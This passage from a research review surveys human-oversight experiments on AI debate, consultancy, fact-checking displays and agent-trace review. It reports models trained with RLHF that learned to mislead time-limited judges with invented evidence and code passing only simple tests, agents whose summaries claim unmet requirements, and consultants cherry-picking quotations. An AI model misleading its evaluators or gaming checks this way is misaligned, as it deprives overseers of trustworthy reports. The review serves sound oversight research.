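Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. When the arguments were added, accuracy was slightly lower in all three groups than with snippets alone.

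Workers who said in a survey afterwards that they had read the snippets had been more accurate, but whether they said they had read the arguments made no difference. Of the 91 who replied, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. When workers saw arguments, each extra snippet in favour of an answer raised the rate at which they chose it by about 4 points, and every ten extra words of argument for it raised the rate by about 1 point.

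### Five minutes, with a reply

The writers had argued for their answers independently, so they didn't point out flaws in each other's arguments. Parrish and colleagues suspected this was why the arguments didn't help. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they hired new writers to rebut the existing arguments.

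They also chose better judges and gave them more time. They hired 32 freelancers and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. These judges assessed each question twice, before and after seeing the counter-arguments, with the story open and up to five minutes each time. For comparison, the judges also assessed other questions with the snippets but no arguments. They answered on a slider whose middle position meant abstaining.

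On the first judgment, the judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.8% with them. After the counter-arguments, the figures were 74.8% and 72.2%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with only 16 judges the study could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining. At first, the bonuses made it worthwhile to abstain only when a judge was less than 60% sure. The judges turned out to be more confident than expected, and some said that they disliked looking indecisive. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid best for anyone less than 75% sure. These are the results for first judgments:

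| Best to abstain when | Arguments shown | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, leaving out abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 60% sure | No | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| Less than 60% sure | Yes | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
| Less than 75% sure | No | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Less than 75% sure | Yes | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |

With the stricter rule, the small disadvantage of seeing arguments disappeared, but abstaining removed more right answers than wrong ones. Without arguments, the share of right answers fell by 11.5 points and the share of wrong answers by 3.4. With arguments, the shares fell by 12.2 and 7.1 points. Abstaining therefore removed more mistakes when judges saw arguments, possibly because the arguments had pushed some of them into wrong answers they weren't sure of. The bonuses may not explain the whole change, since the stricter rule came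 later in the experiment, when the judges had more practice and had received feedback.

### Why arguments helped only when the story was hidden

Judges who couldn't open the story were right 84% of the time in debates with human debaters and 88% with AI debaters. Judges in the two-turn study could open the story and did worse, which is strange because being able to check the text should only help.

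The results differ partly because the experiments compared debate with different things. Michael and colleagues compared it with consultancy, and Khan and colleagues compared it with both consultancy and a question-only group. Parrish and colleagues compared it with the story plus snippets for both answers, so their comparison group already had most of the evidence a debate would provide. In the hidden-story experiments, no human judge saw the quotations without the arguments. Those experiments therefore don't show that the arguments themselves helped people, and the two sets of results may not conflict.

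Judges can also do some of a debater's work when they can read the story. The workers who had only the story were right between 62% and 70% of the time, compared with 60% for the people in Khan and colleagues' experiment who saw only the question. The questions and the people differed, so this comparison is only weak evidence. Parrish and colleagues also tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in a pilot. The differences were small, but extra time helped most when workers had only the story, as one would expect if they were searching it.

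The median worker took 57 seconds with the arguments and 54 without, and so had half a minute left over in both cases. Two arguments of 500 characters come to about 170 words, which take 30 to 60 seconds to read. Since the arguments added only 3 seconds to the median time, most workers must have skimmed them or read less of something else, though the time limit didn't force them to.

The workers' pay may have encouraged them to hurry. They earned $0.15 per question and another $0.40 if they were right. Someone who was right 74% of the time and took 54 seconds per question would earn about $30 per hour of timed work, while someone who used all 90 seconds and was always right would earn $22. Lack of time is an even weaker explanation in the five-minute study, because pilot judges with no time limit took a median of 73 seconds to read the arguments and snippets.

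Parrish and colleagues' writers also produced only one text each per question, whereas the debaters in the hidden-story experiments could respond to each other over several rounds. Poor writing doesn't seem to have been the problem, since the researchers rated the two-turn arguments and counter-arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, although they were rating material from their own experiment. The single-turn writers earned five times as much for persuading a judge of a wrong answer as for persuading one of a right answer. This could have led them to put more effort into arguing for wrong answers, but the ratings were slightly higher for arguments supporting right ones.

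The questions probably matter as well. Some in the two-turn study were about things like a story's mood, and the researchers thought both answers were somewhat defensible. Khan and colleagues had excluded such questions by requiring every careful reader to agree on the answer.

The difference in comparison groups seems to best explain why arguments added nothing, while the questions and the debaters are more likely to explain the low scores. Researchers could test this by using one set of debates and letting half the judges open the story for five minutes. Within each half, some judges would see the whole debate and others only its quotations. None of these studies ran this experiment.

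### Questioning an AI against the clock

In the timed-story experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the AI assistant had the whole story and tried to be helpful. Nobody told it to defend a wrong answer. A second group answered exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers subjects like law and medicine. They had no time limit, but they also had no web search or other source, so this report counts them as having no access.

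Each group answered 100 questions with the assistant and another 100 without it. All questions had four options.

| Who answered | Stories, five minutes | Exam questions, no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| Model alone, using the best of 20 written chains of reasoning | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| People with the model | 76.8% | 75.4% |
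| Combined vote of four people with the model | 86.0% | 78.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 93.5% | 90.0% |

On the stories, people used the assistant mainly to find the right passage. They asked it for quotations and searched the text to check that they were real. When it only paraphrased, they searched for an unusual term it had mentioned, such as "radium gun". The assistant was more useful for factual questions than for interpretation, where it tended to invent things. This fits the finding that snippets help hurried readers, though here the judge decided what to look for.

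Having a text to check may also have helped people match their confidence to their accuracy. On the stories, the average gap between the two fell from 17 points without the assistant to 7 with it. On the exam questions, where people couldn't look anything up, the gap grew from 6 to 12. Only four people did each task, so this is only suggestive.

Each task originally had five people. One of the story readers scored 89% alone in five minutes, while the other four averaged 49%. Bowman and colleagues concluded that this person was probably an unusually good speed-reader and excluded them, because the experiment needed people who couldn't do the task alone. Including them would have raised the unassisted average to about 57%. Bowman and colleagues also excluded someone who did unusually well on the exam questions. They acknowledge that removing people who needed no help makes it harder to notice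 when help is useless.

Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which is not allowed in strict sandwiching. They don't seem to have learned much from this, since their accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work.

### What people brought to the exam questions

Bowman and colleagues thought that people did well partly because they cross-examined the assistant. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggested a simpler explanation for the exam questions: people answered the ones they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

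A rough calculation shows how far this could go. If people know 43% of the answers and guess the others, they score about 57%, which is what they scored alone. If they instead take the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right 57.2% of the time on those questions, they score:

43% + 57% × 57.2% ≈ 76%

The actual figure was 75.4%. The calculation is generous, because questions that people can't answer are probably harder for the model too. Still, it shows that a person and a model together can score higher than either alone, even if the person has no skill at catching the model's mistakes. That advantage shrinks as models learn the facts that people used to supply.

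In the transcripts, people sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. A second dataset with a stronger model showed the same pattern. This is weaker evidence against long conversations than it looks, because people presumably ask more about questions they find hard, so longer conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if every message helped.

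For the stories, the number of messages was the same for right and wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues point out that the strategy would have been useless there, since nobody had time to read the story and find out whether they knew the answer. The result for the timed stories is therefore less open to this criticism than the result for the exam questions.

### Twenty minutes of research online

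Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with subjects that few people know: contract law, evidence law, surgery or medicine, and Lojban, an invented language. In both, participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It answered 75% of the questions correctly.

In one experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. They couldn't look anything up, and they spent a median of about seven minutes per question. Their accuracy rose from about 55% before the chat to 71% after, but they would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave.

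Half of the judges had first read AI-written arguments for both options. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The arguments did seem to help on the questions that the AI got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

Each person had one question that the AI had got wrong when the researchers tested it. People still found the right answer in 72 of these 192 cases, but in 20 of the 72 the AI had switched to the right answer during the chat. In another 40 of the 72, people noticed the AI contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. People would find fewer contradictions if the AI were more consistent.

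The second experiment is closer to a time limit on material that judges can search freely. The researchers hired 106 freelancers and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants made a first guess, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. GPT-4 also gave half of them a list of things to look up.

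The list didn't help, as people who had it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to be useful. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. The researchers then added a $15 bonus for each right answer and told people they could go over 20 minutes. Among the remaining 39 participants, the difference disappeared.

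A score of 74% is almost exactly what people would get by always believing the AI. Ten others did the research without seeing the AI's answer and averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but seeing the AI's answer may have raised the scores of the weakest researchers and lowered those of the strongest.

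Doing research also made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers, so the research helped people somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones, but someone who weighs evidence well should, on average, become less sure of a false answer as they read more about it. Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant who checked three claims in the explanation and found them all true might trust the conclusion more, even if the mistake was in the last step.

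Another possible reason is that, for the questions GPT-4 got wrong, the most easily found web pages would mislead even a careful person. Having a larger group research the same questions without seeing the AI's answer would help separate the two explanations.

### Models that learned to convince hurried readers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how well people under time limits judge a model's answers before and after the model is trained with reinforcement learning. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the model had correctly answered a question about a story, and they could consult the story. Ten students had ten minutes to judge the model's answer to a programming problem, and they could run the code. The models were small and are now long out of date.

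| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after training | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of arguments about stories | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

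The models hardly got better at the tasks. In the first row, people ended up wrong 58.5% of the time when choosing between two answers, which is worse than chance. After training, the story model invented more convincing evidence and defended its wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote tangled code that failed on hard inputs but passed the few simple tests people tried.

The three-minute limit applied only to the people who checked the results, although people often describe the experiment as training a model against evaluators who are short of time. The reward in the first row imitated ratings from people who had no time limit. No comparison group of readers had unlimited time, so the figures aren't enough to tell how many of the mistakes were due to the limit.

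The training had a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model being trained saw only the first few hundred words of each story, which in about 87% of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer. The automatic judge that assigned the rewards never saw the story and couldn't check the answers, so the model had little to learn except how to sound right.

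Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story versions with a newer model, written reasoning before each answer, and the full text for both the model and the automatic judge. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the problem disappeared. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, the model learned very little. They report that the original researchers defended the missing text as part of the design, because human judges in earlier work couldn't read it either. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. The original figures still show that people with three minutes and access to the story can do very badly against misleading answers, but they are poor evidence that ordinary training produces such answers.

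### Setting a limit from pilot reading times

A suitable time limit is long enough that the experiment doesn't become a test of reading speed, but short enough that people can't do without the AI. To set it, researchers need to measure in a pilot how long people spend on the AI's material and how long they take to read the whole source.

The two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues is a good model for the first. In the pilot, judges read the arguments and snippets with no time limit and without the story. Three quarters of the judgments by the 16 best judges took no more than 101 seconds. When these judges later got the story, three quarters of their judgments took at most another 195 seconds. The researchers rounded the total of 296 seconds to a limit of five minutes. About a quarter of judgments would run out of time if the same people are slow at both steps, and fewer if speed at one step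 is unrelated to speed at the other. Five minutes is also far too short to read the whole story.

A single limit can still fail, as the speed-reader showed. Researchers could instead time each judge on a practice story and allow a fixed share of that time. If that share were a quarter, someone who needs 24 minutes for a story would get six minutes, and someone who needs ten would get two and a half. The limit should also grow with the length of the text. If some people will still be too fast to include, researchers should set the rule for excluding them before anyone sees the results.

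Researchers must also decide whether reading the AI's arguments counts toward the judge's time limit. If every condition has the same total limit, the experiment tests whether the arguments are worth the time they take, which is usually what matters when attention is scarce. Giving judges extra time for the arguments tests whether they help when judges have just as much time for other reading. The two designs can give opposite answers, so a report should state which one the experiment used.

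The pilot should check that the time limit restricts how much people read. In Wen and colleagues' story task, people used the full three minutes. In the single-turn study, most people stopped well before 90 seconds, so their pay probably limited their reading more than the timer did. Paying by the hour, with a bonus for accuracy, removes the reason to rush. Software can also record which parts of the source each judge opened, since two people given the same amount of time may read different pages.

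Every experiment of this kind needs a group that has the source and the same time limit but no AI. Testing several limits is also worthwhile, for example two minutes, five minutes and no limit. If the AI raises accuracy at two minutes but makes no difference without a limit, it was saving judges time. If it still helps when judges can read everything at their own pace, it is probably helping them understand what they read.

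## Choosing which parts of the AI's output to show

An experimenter can keep the judge's access to the source fixed and vary how much of the AI's own output the judge sees. An AI that checks a fact may produce a verdict, an explanation, a confidence score and a list of web pages. The judge could see all of these or only the web pages. Hiding one part at a time shows what that part contributes:

| Part of the output | What hiding it tests |
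|---|---|
| Answer | Whether the judge simply adopts it |
| Explanation | Whether the reasons help the judge find mistakes or just make the answer more convincing |
| Stated confidence | Whether the judge relies on the AI more when it is more likely to be right |
| Evidence | Whether the AI's research is useful to the judge |
| Opposing critique | Whether a second opinion helps more than a one-sided case |
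| Later rebuttals | Whether replies add anything once both sides have stated their views |

### What a final answer can't reveal

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a small formal example of the limits of judging by the answer alone. Each worked solution has a single digit from 0 to 9 as its final answer and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, which makes 20 possible solutions. These form ten pairs, each with one valid and one flawed solution that a judge who reads only the final answer cannot tell apart. Any marking rules this judge applies, however long and careful, must give both solutions in a pair the same mark.

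A second judge who reads only the reasoning can tell valid reasoning from flawed but can't tell an answer of 3 from an answer of 8. Together, the two judges can distinguish all 20 solutions. Mahran proves more generally that an extra observer adds information only if it separates at least one pair that all the existing observers confuse. The same is true of extra output, so showing the judge an AI's confidence can't help if the AI reports 95% for everything.

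The example shows what a judge could notice, but real judges may notice less, since someone who reads the reasoning can still miss the flaw. Whether the flaw matters also depends on what the judge has to decide. If the judge only has to decide whether the final answer is 7, and can check that some other way, flawed reasoning that happens to reach 7 does no harm. The flaw does matter if the AI will use the same method on the next problem.

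### Checking facts with and without the AI's verdict

The most detailed test with people comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online whether sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were accurate. All participants could search the web. An AI fact-checker had already researched each sentence, and its output included search results, quoted evidence from web pages, reasoning about each claim, a verdict and a confidence score. The researchers calculated the score by running the fact-checker up to 50 times per sentence and counting how often it reached the same verdict.

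Over all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and people working alone 75.1%. The researchers therefore concentrated on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right about only 60.5% of these, so people had more to contribute. The researchers split the participants into ten groups of about 72. One group worked alone, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows five of the ten groups:

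| What people saw | Accuracy on all 280 | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

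The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row, since 0.605 × 86% + 0.395 × 45% comes to about 69.8%.

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people a great deal when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out. Seeing only the search results and evidence helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. An AI can draw the wrong conclusion from good web pages, and a reader who sees only the pages can draw a different one. Hurried readers in the story experiments similarly gained from snippets but not from arguments.

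The confidence score didn't stop people from following bad verdicts. When the AI was wrong about a sentence, people who saw its verdict and confidence score did significantly worse than people working alone, even though the scores were fairly accurate and were all low for these sentences. People who saw only the verdict also did worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Showing the two opposing outputs neither helped nor hurt much. Together they were twice as long as the next longest version, so people may have stopped reading. The researchers also hadn't trained the AI to argue for both sides.

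People who saw evidence beat those working alone (*p* = 0.023), but this result is less firm than the *p*-value suggests because the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the same baseline. If none of them worked and the nine tests were independent, the chance of at least one *p*-value that low would be nearly one in five. Evidence's 3.5-point lead over the version with reasoning and a verdict wasn't statistically significant.

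The benefit also disappeared with practice. When the researchers went back to the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on these sentences had risen to 74.1%, and evidence no longer made a clear difference. The full output with a confidence score now significantly lowered accuracy, to 70.0%. In a separate test, a bonus for accuracy didn't stop people from following wrong verdicts.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried to reduce this deference by showing people up to three candidate answers in shuffled order, each with a short reason, and hiding the AI's confidence. Their 416 raters judged 3,957 items, deciding, for example, whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. The researchers took the most common answer among three raters.

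Raters' overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% with the AI's candidate answers. But on items the AI got wrong, their accuracy was 36.7% without help and only 20.6% with it. On items the AI got right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with help. When the AI's top choice was wrong but the right answer was also on the list, raters picked the right answer only 11% of the time in one dataset and 16% in another, although nobody had told them which answer was the AI's top choice. Perhaps the AI had argued more convincingly for that answer.

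In another condition, the AI broke each task into steps and filled in the ones it was confident about. This was meant to leave the hard parts to people, but in one dataset the AI filled in 96% of the steps. On items the AI got wrong, accuracy was 21.8% with this help and 36.2% without it. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions don't prove that the help caused the differences.

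### Reviewing an AI agent's work

An AI agent that does a task on the web leaves a long record of pages, clicks and reasoning, most of which a reviewer doesn't need. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined the records of 96 tasks and found an average of 12 steps per task, only three of which mattered for checking the answer.

The result alone may not be enough, though. If an agent looks for the cheapest flat in Highland Park when the user asked for Detroit, the flat it finds may look plausible. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned finished records into diagrams and had 20 people look for errors. People found errors better with the diagram than in a prompt-only condition, and they succeeded mainly when they compared several kinds of evidence. Some errors were impossible to spot from the final output, as in Mahran's example.

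A summary can also leave out the step that went wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies with employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants had an agent work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

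The second study compared three kinds of summary. The table shows how often people judged the agent's result correctly:

| Summary | When the result was wrong | When the result was right |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of the task's requirements, with the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% |

The ranking is uncertain because the study had only 12 participants and each summary covered different tasks. The participants' written explanations of their decisions are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong result often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake because it can show a sensible plan without showing that the agent carried out one of the steps badly.

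In the third study, the researchers compared the full record with and without the checklist, again with 12 people but with the tasks balanced. Accuracy was 77% with the checklist and 73% without, too small a difference to mean much. People who correctly rejected a wrong result took an average of 230 seconds with the checklist and 271 without. But people who accepted a wrong result were more confident with the checklist, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The checklist relied on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, people saw a green tick next to that requirement.

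Zhang and colleagues had 14 people check an agent's answers. For some answers, people saw the web pages the agent had used, with its searches and filters still in place, and for others they had ordinary source links. The pages cut the average time for a correct response from 168 seconds to 130. Accuracy was 82.1% with the pages and 75.0% with the links, a difference that could be due to chance. Confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7 with the pages, but when the agent was wrong, people using them still responded incorrectly about a third of the time.

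In both comparisons, everyone could still open the full record. The comparisons therefore test whether a guide helps people find their way through it, and don't show how well people would do with only a summary.

### Asking for the judge's answer first

People might defer less to the AI if they had to commit to an answer before seeing its answer. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research, including *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), as evidence that this can reduce over-reliance.

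A quick guess may not be enough, however. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' online research experiment guessed before they read GPT-4's answer, but did no better than they would have by always believing it. They had done no research before guessing, so they had little reason to stand by their guesses. The experiment had no group that saw GPT-4's answer without guessing first, so guessing may still have helped a little.

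Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's can also backfire if people cling to a wrong first answer. To measure both effects, an experiment needs three groups with the same total time: one that sees the AI's answer from the start, one that sees it after committing, and one that never sees it. The second group should be able to do some research before committing, and the researchers should record its answers before and after it sees the AI's. This would show how many mistakes the AI corrected and how many right answers it overturned.

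### One critique or a full debate

Elasky and colleagues tested how much of an exchange an AI judge needs to see. In their setup, one model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution and chooses whether to agree with it. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct, and sees one of four versions:

- the proposed solution alone;
- the solution and the proposer's defence of it, which is open consultancy;
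- the solution and the critic's opening statement;
- a full debate, in which the proposer and critic go on to rebut each other.

They scored judges by *macro-F1*, which runs from 0 to 1. The first step is to calculate two F1 scores, one for how well the judge identifies right solutions and one for wrong solutions:

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

For wrong solutions, *P* is the share of the judge's rejections that were justified, and *R* is the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejected. The macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, and it penalises a judge who accepts everything. If the proposer is right 60% of the time, such a judge has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 0.375.

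The table gives the results from the researchers' later write-up, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which added mathematics problems:

| Task | Stronger model / judge | Solution alone | With a defence | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
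| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Compared with the solution alone, one critique clearly helped in four of the eight rows, raising the score by between 0.07 and 0.19. The researchers count five rows where debate helped because they compare it with the one-sided defence, which lowered judges' scores in all three maths rows. The fifth is the maths row for gpt-oss, where the judge scored 0.750 with the solution alone, 0.682 with the defence and 0.746 with the debate.

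In the original logic and code experiments, critiques helped only when the critic was better than the judge. They mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions, for example by giving an input on which a program would fail. Longer transcripts alone don't explain the gain on code, because adding a second consultant did not close the gap.

The judges also had to check what the critic claimed. In the three pairings where the critique helped, a review of correct verdicts found that the judges had nearly always done some checking of their own. The gpt-oss judge on code did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it tended to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it.

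Even the better judges may have been following the critic more than checking it. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop probably occurred because critics make more mistakes on harder problems, but the researchers also suspect that the judge was accepting the critic's output without properly checking it. A dishonest critic could easily mislead such a judge, even though a good critic helps it.

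The experiment doesn't test that danger, since nobody told the critic to oppose a correct solution. A commenter on the write-up objected that the setup was closer to an elaborate grading system than to adversarial debate, and worried that macro-F1 might overstate debate's performance. In response, the researchers reported ordinary accuracy, which was 2.5 to 10.9 points higher with debate than with a defence in the five rows they count as successes.

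Rebuttals barely changed judges' scores. Averaged over the eight rows, judges scored 0.761 with one critique and 0.757 with the full debate. In the three original pairings where the critique helped, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same with and without rebuttals. The critic's opening statement already contained its main objection, and judges who had read it scored within three points of the critic, so they had little more to gain from following the critic.

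Rebuttals may matter more when the critic is dishonest, because they let the proposer expose false objections. That may be why Alice's replies helped in the training experiment with a weakened judge.

### More to check and more to defer to

Whatever the judge sees of the AI's output can be checked, but it can also be taken on trust. An AI's answer is especially easy to adopt, as the image judges did almost every time they saw the first player's answer. Whether showing more helps overall depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI is right a share *q* of the time, the figures from Jain and colleagues give these accuracies for people who saw:

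- search results and evidence: 79.3% × *q* + 64% × (1 − *q*)
- search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict: 86% × *q* + 45% × (1 − *q*)

People are equally accurate with and without the AI's reasoning and verdict when the AI is right about 74% of the time. They do better without them when the AI is less accurate than that, and better with them when it is more accurate. But once the AI is right more than about 76% of the time, accepting its verdict without asking anyone would be more accurate than either. Showing people everything is therefore the best of the three choices only when the AI is right about 74% to 76% of the time. These limits are rough, since people would probably trust a more accurate AI more, but the calculation shows why a fuller display can be hard to justify even when it raises people's accuracy.

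The share of wrong AI answers in a test can determine which display gives judges the highest accuracy. Researchers should report judges' accuracy separately for questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, 100 ordinary questions will include only about ten mistakes, too few to measure how well judges catch them. Researchers can add questions that the AI gets wrong, then weight the two accuracies by how often the AI is right and wrong in normal use.

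## When partial information misleads more than none

Judges with no access to the source can at least tell that they are guessing, while judges with partial access have real evidence and must work out how much it proves. That depends on how the evidence was selected. Three quotations drawn at random from a story are a fair sample of it, but the same three may prove nothing if a consultant chose them to persuade the judge. Judges who miss the difference can end up further from the truth than if they had seen nothing.

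### Why free evidence can't hurt an ideal judge

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a coherent decision-maker never does worse, on average, by looking at free evidence before deciding. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an early version of the argument in a 1931 article by Hosiasson and adds that Frank Ramsey had reached the same result in an unpublished note.

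The proof is short. Suppose that a judge has to choose an act *a*, such as backing one of two answers, and could first look at some evidence *e*. Let *P*(*e*) be the chance of seeing each possible piece of evidence, and *U*(*a*|*e*) the expected payoff of each act once the judge has seen it. The judge's expected payoff is:

- deciding now: max over *a* of [ Σ *P*(*e*) × *U*(*a*|*e*) ]
- looking first: Σ *P*(*e*) × [ max over *a* of *U*(*a*|*e*) ]

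A judge's expected payoff can't be lower with the evidence than without it, because a judge who looks can still choose the same act whatever the evidence is. It is higher if some possible evidence would change the judge's choice.

David Blackwell's work from the early 1950s extends this to comparing sources of information. One source is at least as useful as another for every decision if someone could produce the second from the first by discarding information or adding noise. So for an ideal judge, full access is at least as good as partial access, which is at least as good as none.

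*P*(*e*) must be the real chance of seeing each piece of evidence, given the habits of whoever selects it. Judges who are wrong about the selection will still expect to gain from looking, but they base that expectation on the wrong probabilities.

### Ten passages, three of them shown

In an invented example of how large the error can be, ten passages in a story bear on a question with two possible answers. Seven support the true answer and three the false one. The judge knows the split is seven to three, but not which answer has seven supporting passages.

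A coin toss assigns one answer to a consultant, who then shows the judge three genuine quotations that favour it. There are seven such quotations for the true answer and only three for the false one, but the judge sees three in either case.

Suppose seven of a text's ten passages favour the true answer and three favour the false one. A consultant, who is equally likely to be arguing for either answer, shows the judge three passages that favour the consultant's answer, and the judge mistakes them for random draws. If the consultant's answer is true, the chance that three random passages all favour it is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8, or 35 in 120. If the answer is false, the chance is 3/10 × 2/9 × 1/8, or 1 in 120. The judge therefore puts the odds at 35 to 1 and is 97% sure that the answer is true. The correct figure is 50%, because the consultant could have shown three favourable passages either way.

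If this judge has to pick an answer, they will be right half the time, the same as if they had guessed, but their confidence will be poorly calibrated. Under the logarithmic score from the story experiments, without the deduction for extra rounds, a judge who has seen nothing and says 50% scores −1 bit. The judge who trusts the consultant scores −0.04 when the consultant is right and −5.17 when the consultant is wrong, which averages about −2.6.

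Accuracy can also fall if the judge starts with some idea of the answer. For a judge whose hunches are right 60% of the time, the odds in favor of a hunch are only 3 to 2, too low to outweigh the 35 to 1. The judge will follow the consultant every time, and their accuracy will drop from 60% to 50%.

The table gives average log scores for different numbers of passages. When a consultant arguing for the false answer has to show more than three passages, the extra ones count against it.

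| Passages shown (of ten) | Random passages | Consultant's choice, judge thinks it is random | Consultant's choice, judge knows how it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.88 | −1.13 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.60 | −1.00 |
| 3 | −0.62 | −2.61 | −1.00 |
| 4 | −0.48 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.33 | −1.29 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.17 | −0.50 | 0 |

A judge who thinks the three passages were chosen at random expects to score −0.62 but actually scores −2.61. This judge does worse with each passage up to the third, and even after seeing half the evidence does worse than someone who has seen none. Readers would therefore learn little about how well informed judges were from a report that they saw "50% of the relevant material."

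The size of the loss also depends on the consultant being wrong half the time. If consultants were right more than about 81% of the time, even the trusting judge would score better than a judge who always answered 50%.

### Asking for a fourth passage

A judge who understands how the passages were selected can ask the consultant for a fourth favourable one. Only a consultant with the true answer has one, so the judge can tell from the reply whether the answer is true. This is why the last column of the table rises from −1 to 0.

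The same request helps the trusting judge much less. If the fourth passage goes against the consultant, this judge's odds fall from 35:1 to 15:1, so the judge is still 94% sure of the consultant's answer.

The judge could also ask a neutral person to draw the fourth passage at random from the seven that remain. If the consultant's answer is false, all seven are against it. If the answer is true, four of the seven favour it. A favourable draw proves the consultant right, and an unfavourable one lowers the probability that the answer is true to 30%. A judge who reasons this way is right about 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a judge who sees one random passage and has no consultant. The consultant's three passages prove nothing alone, but they make the random one more informative because the judge knows what the consultant has removed.

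Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, reach a related conclusion about biased researchers who choose which cases to study. If the evaluator anticipates the selection, the selected cases can be more informative than a random sample. This holds for some noise distributions, including the normal, but not others.

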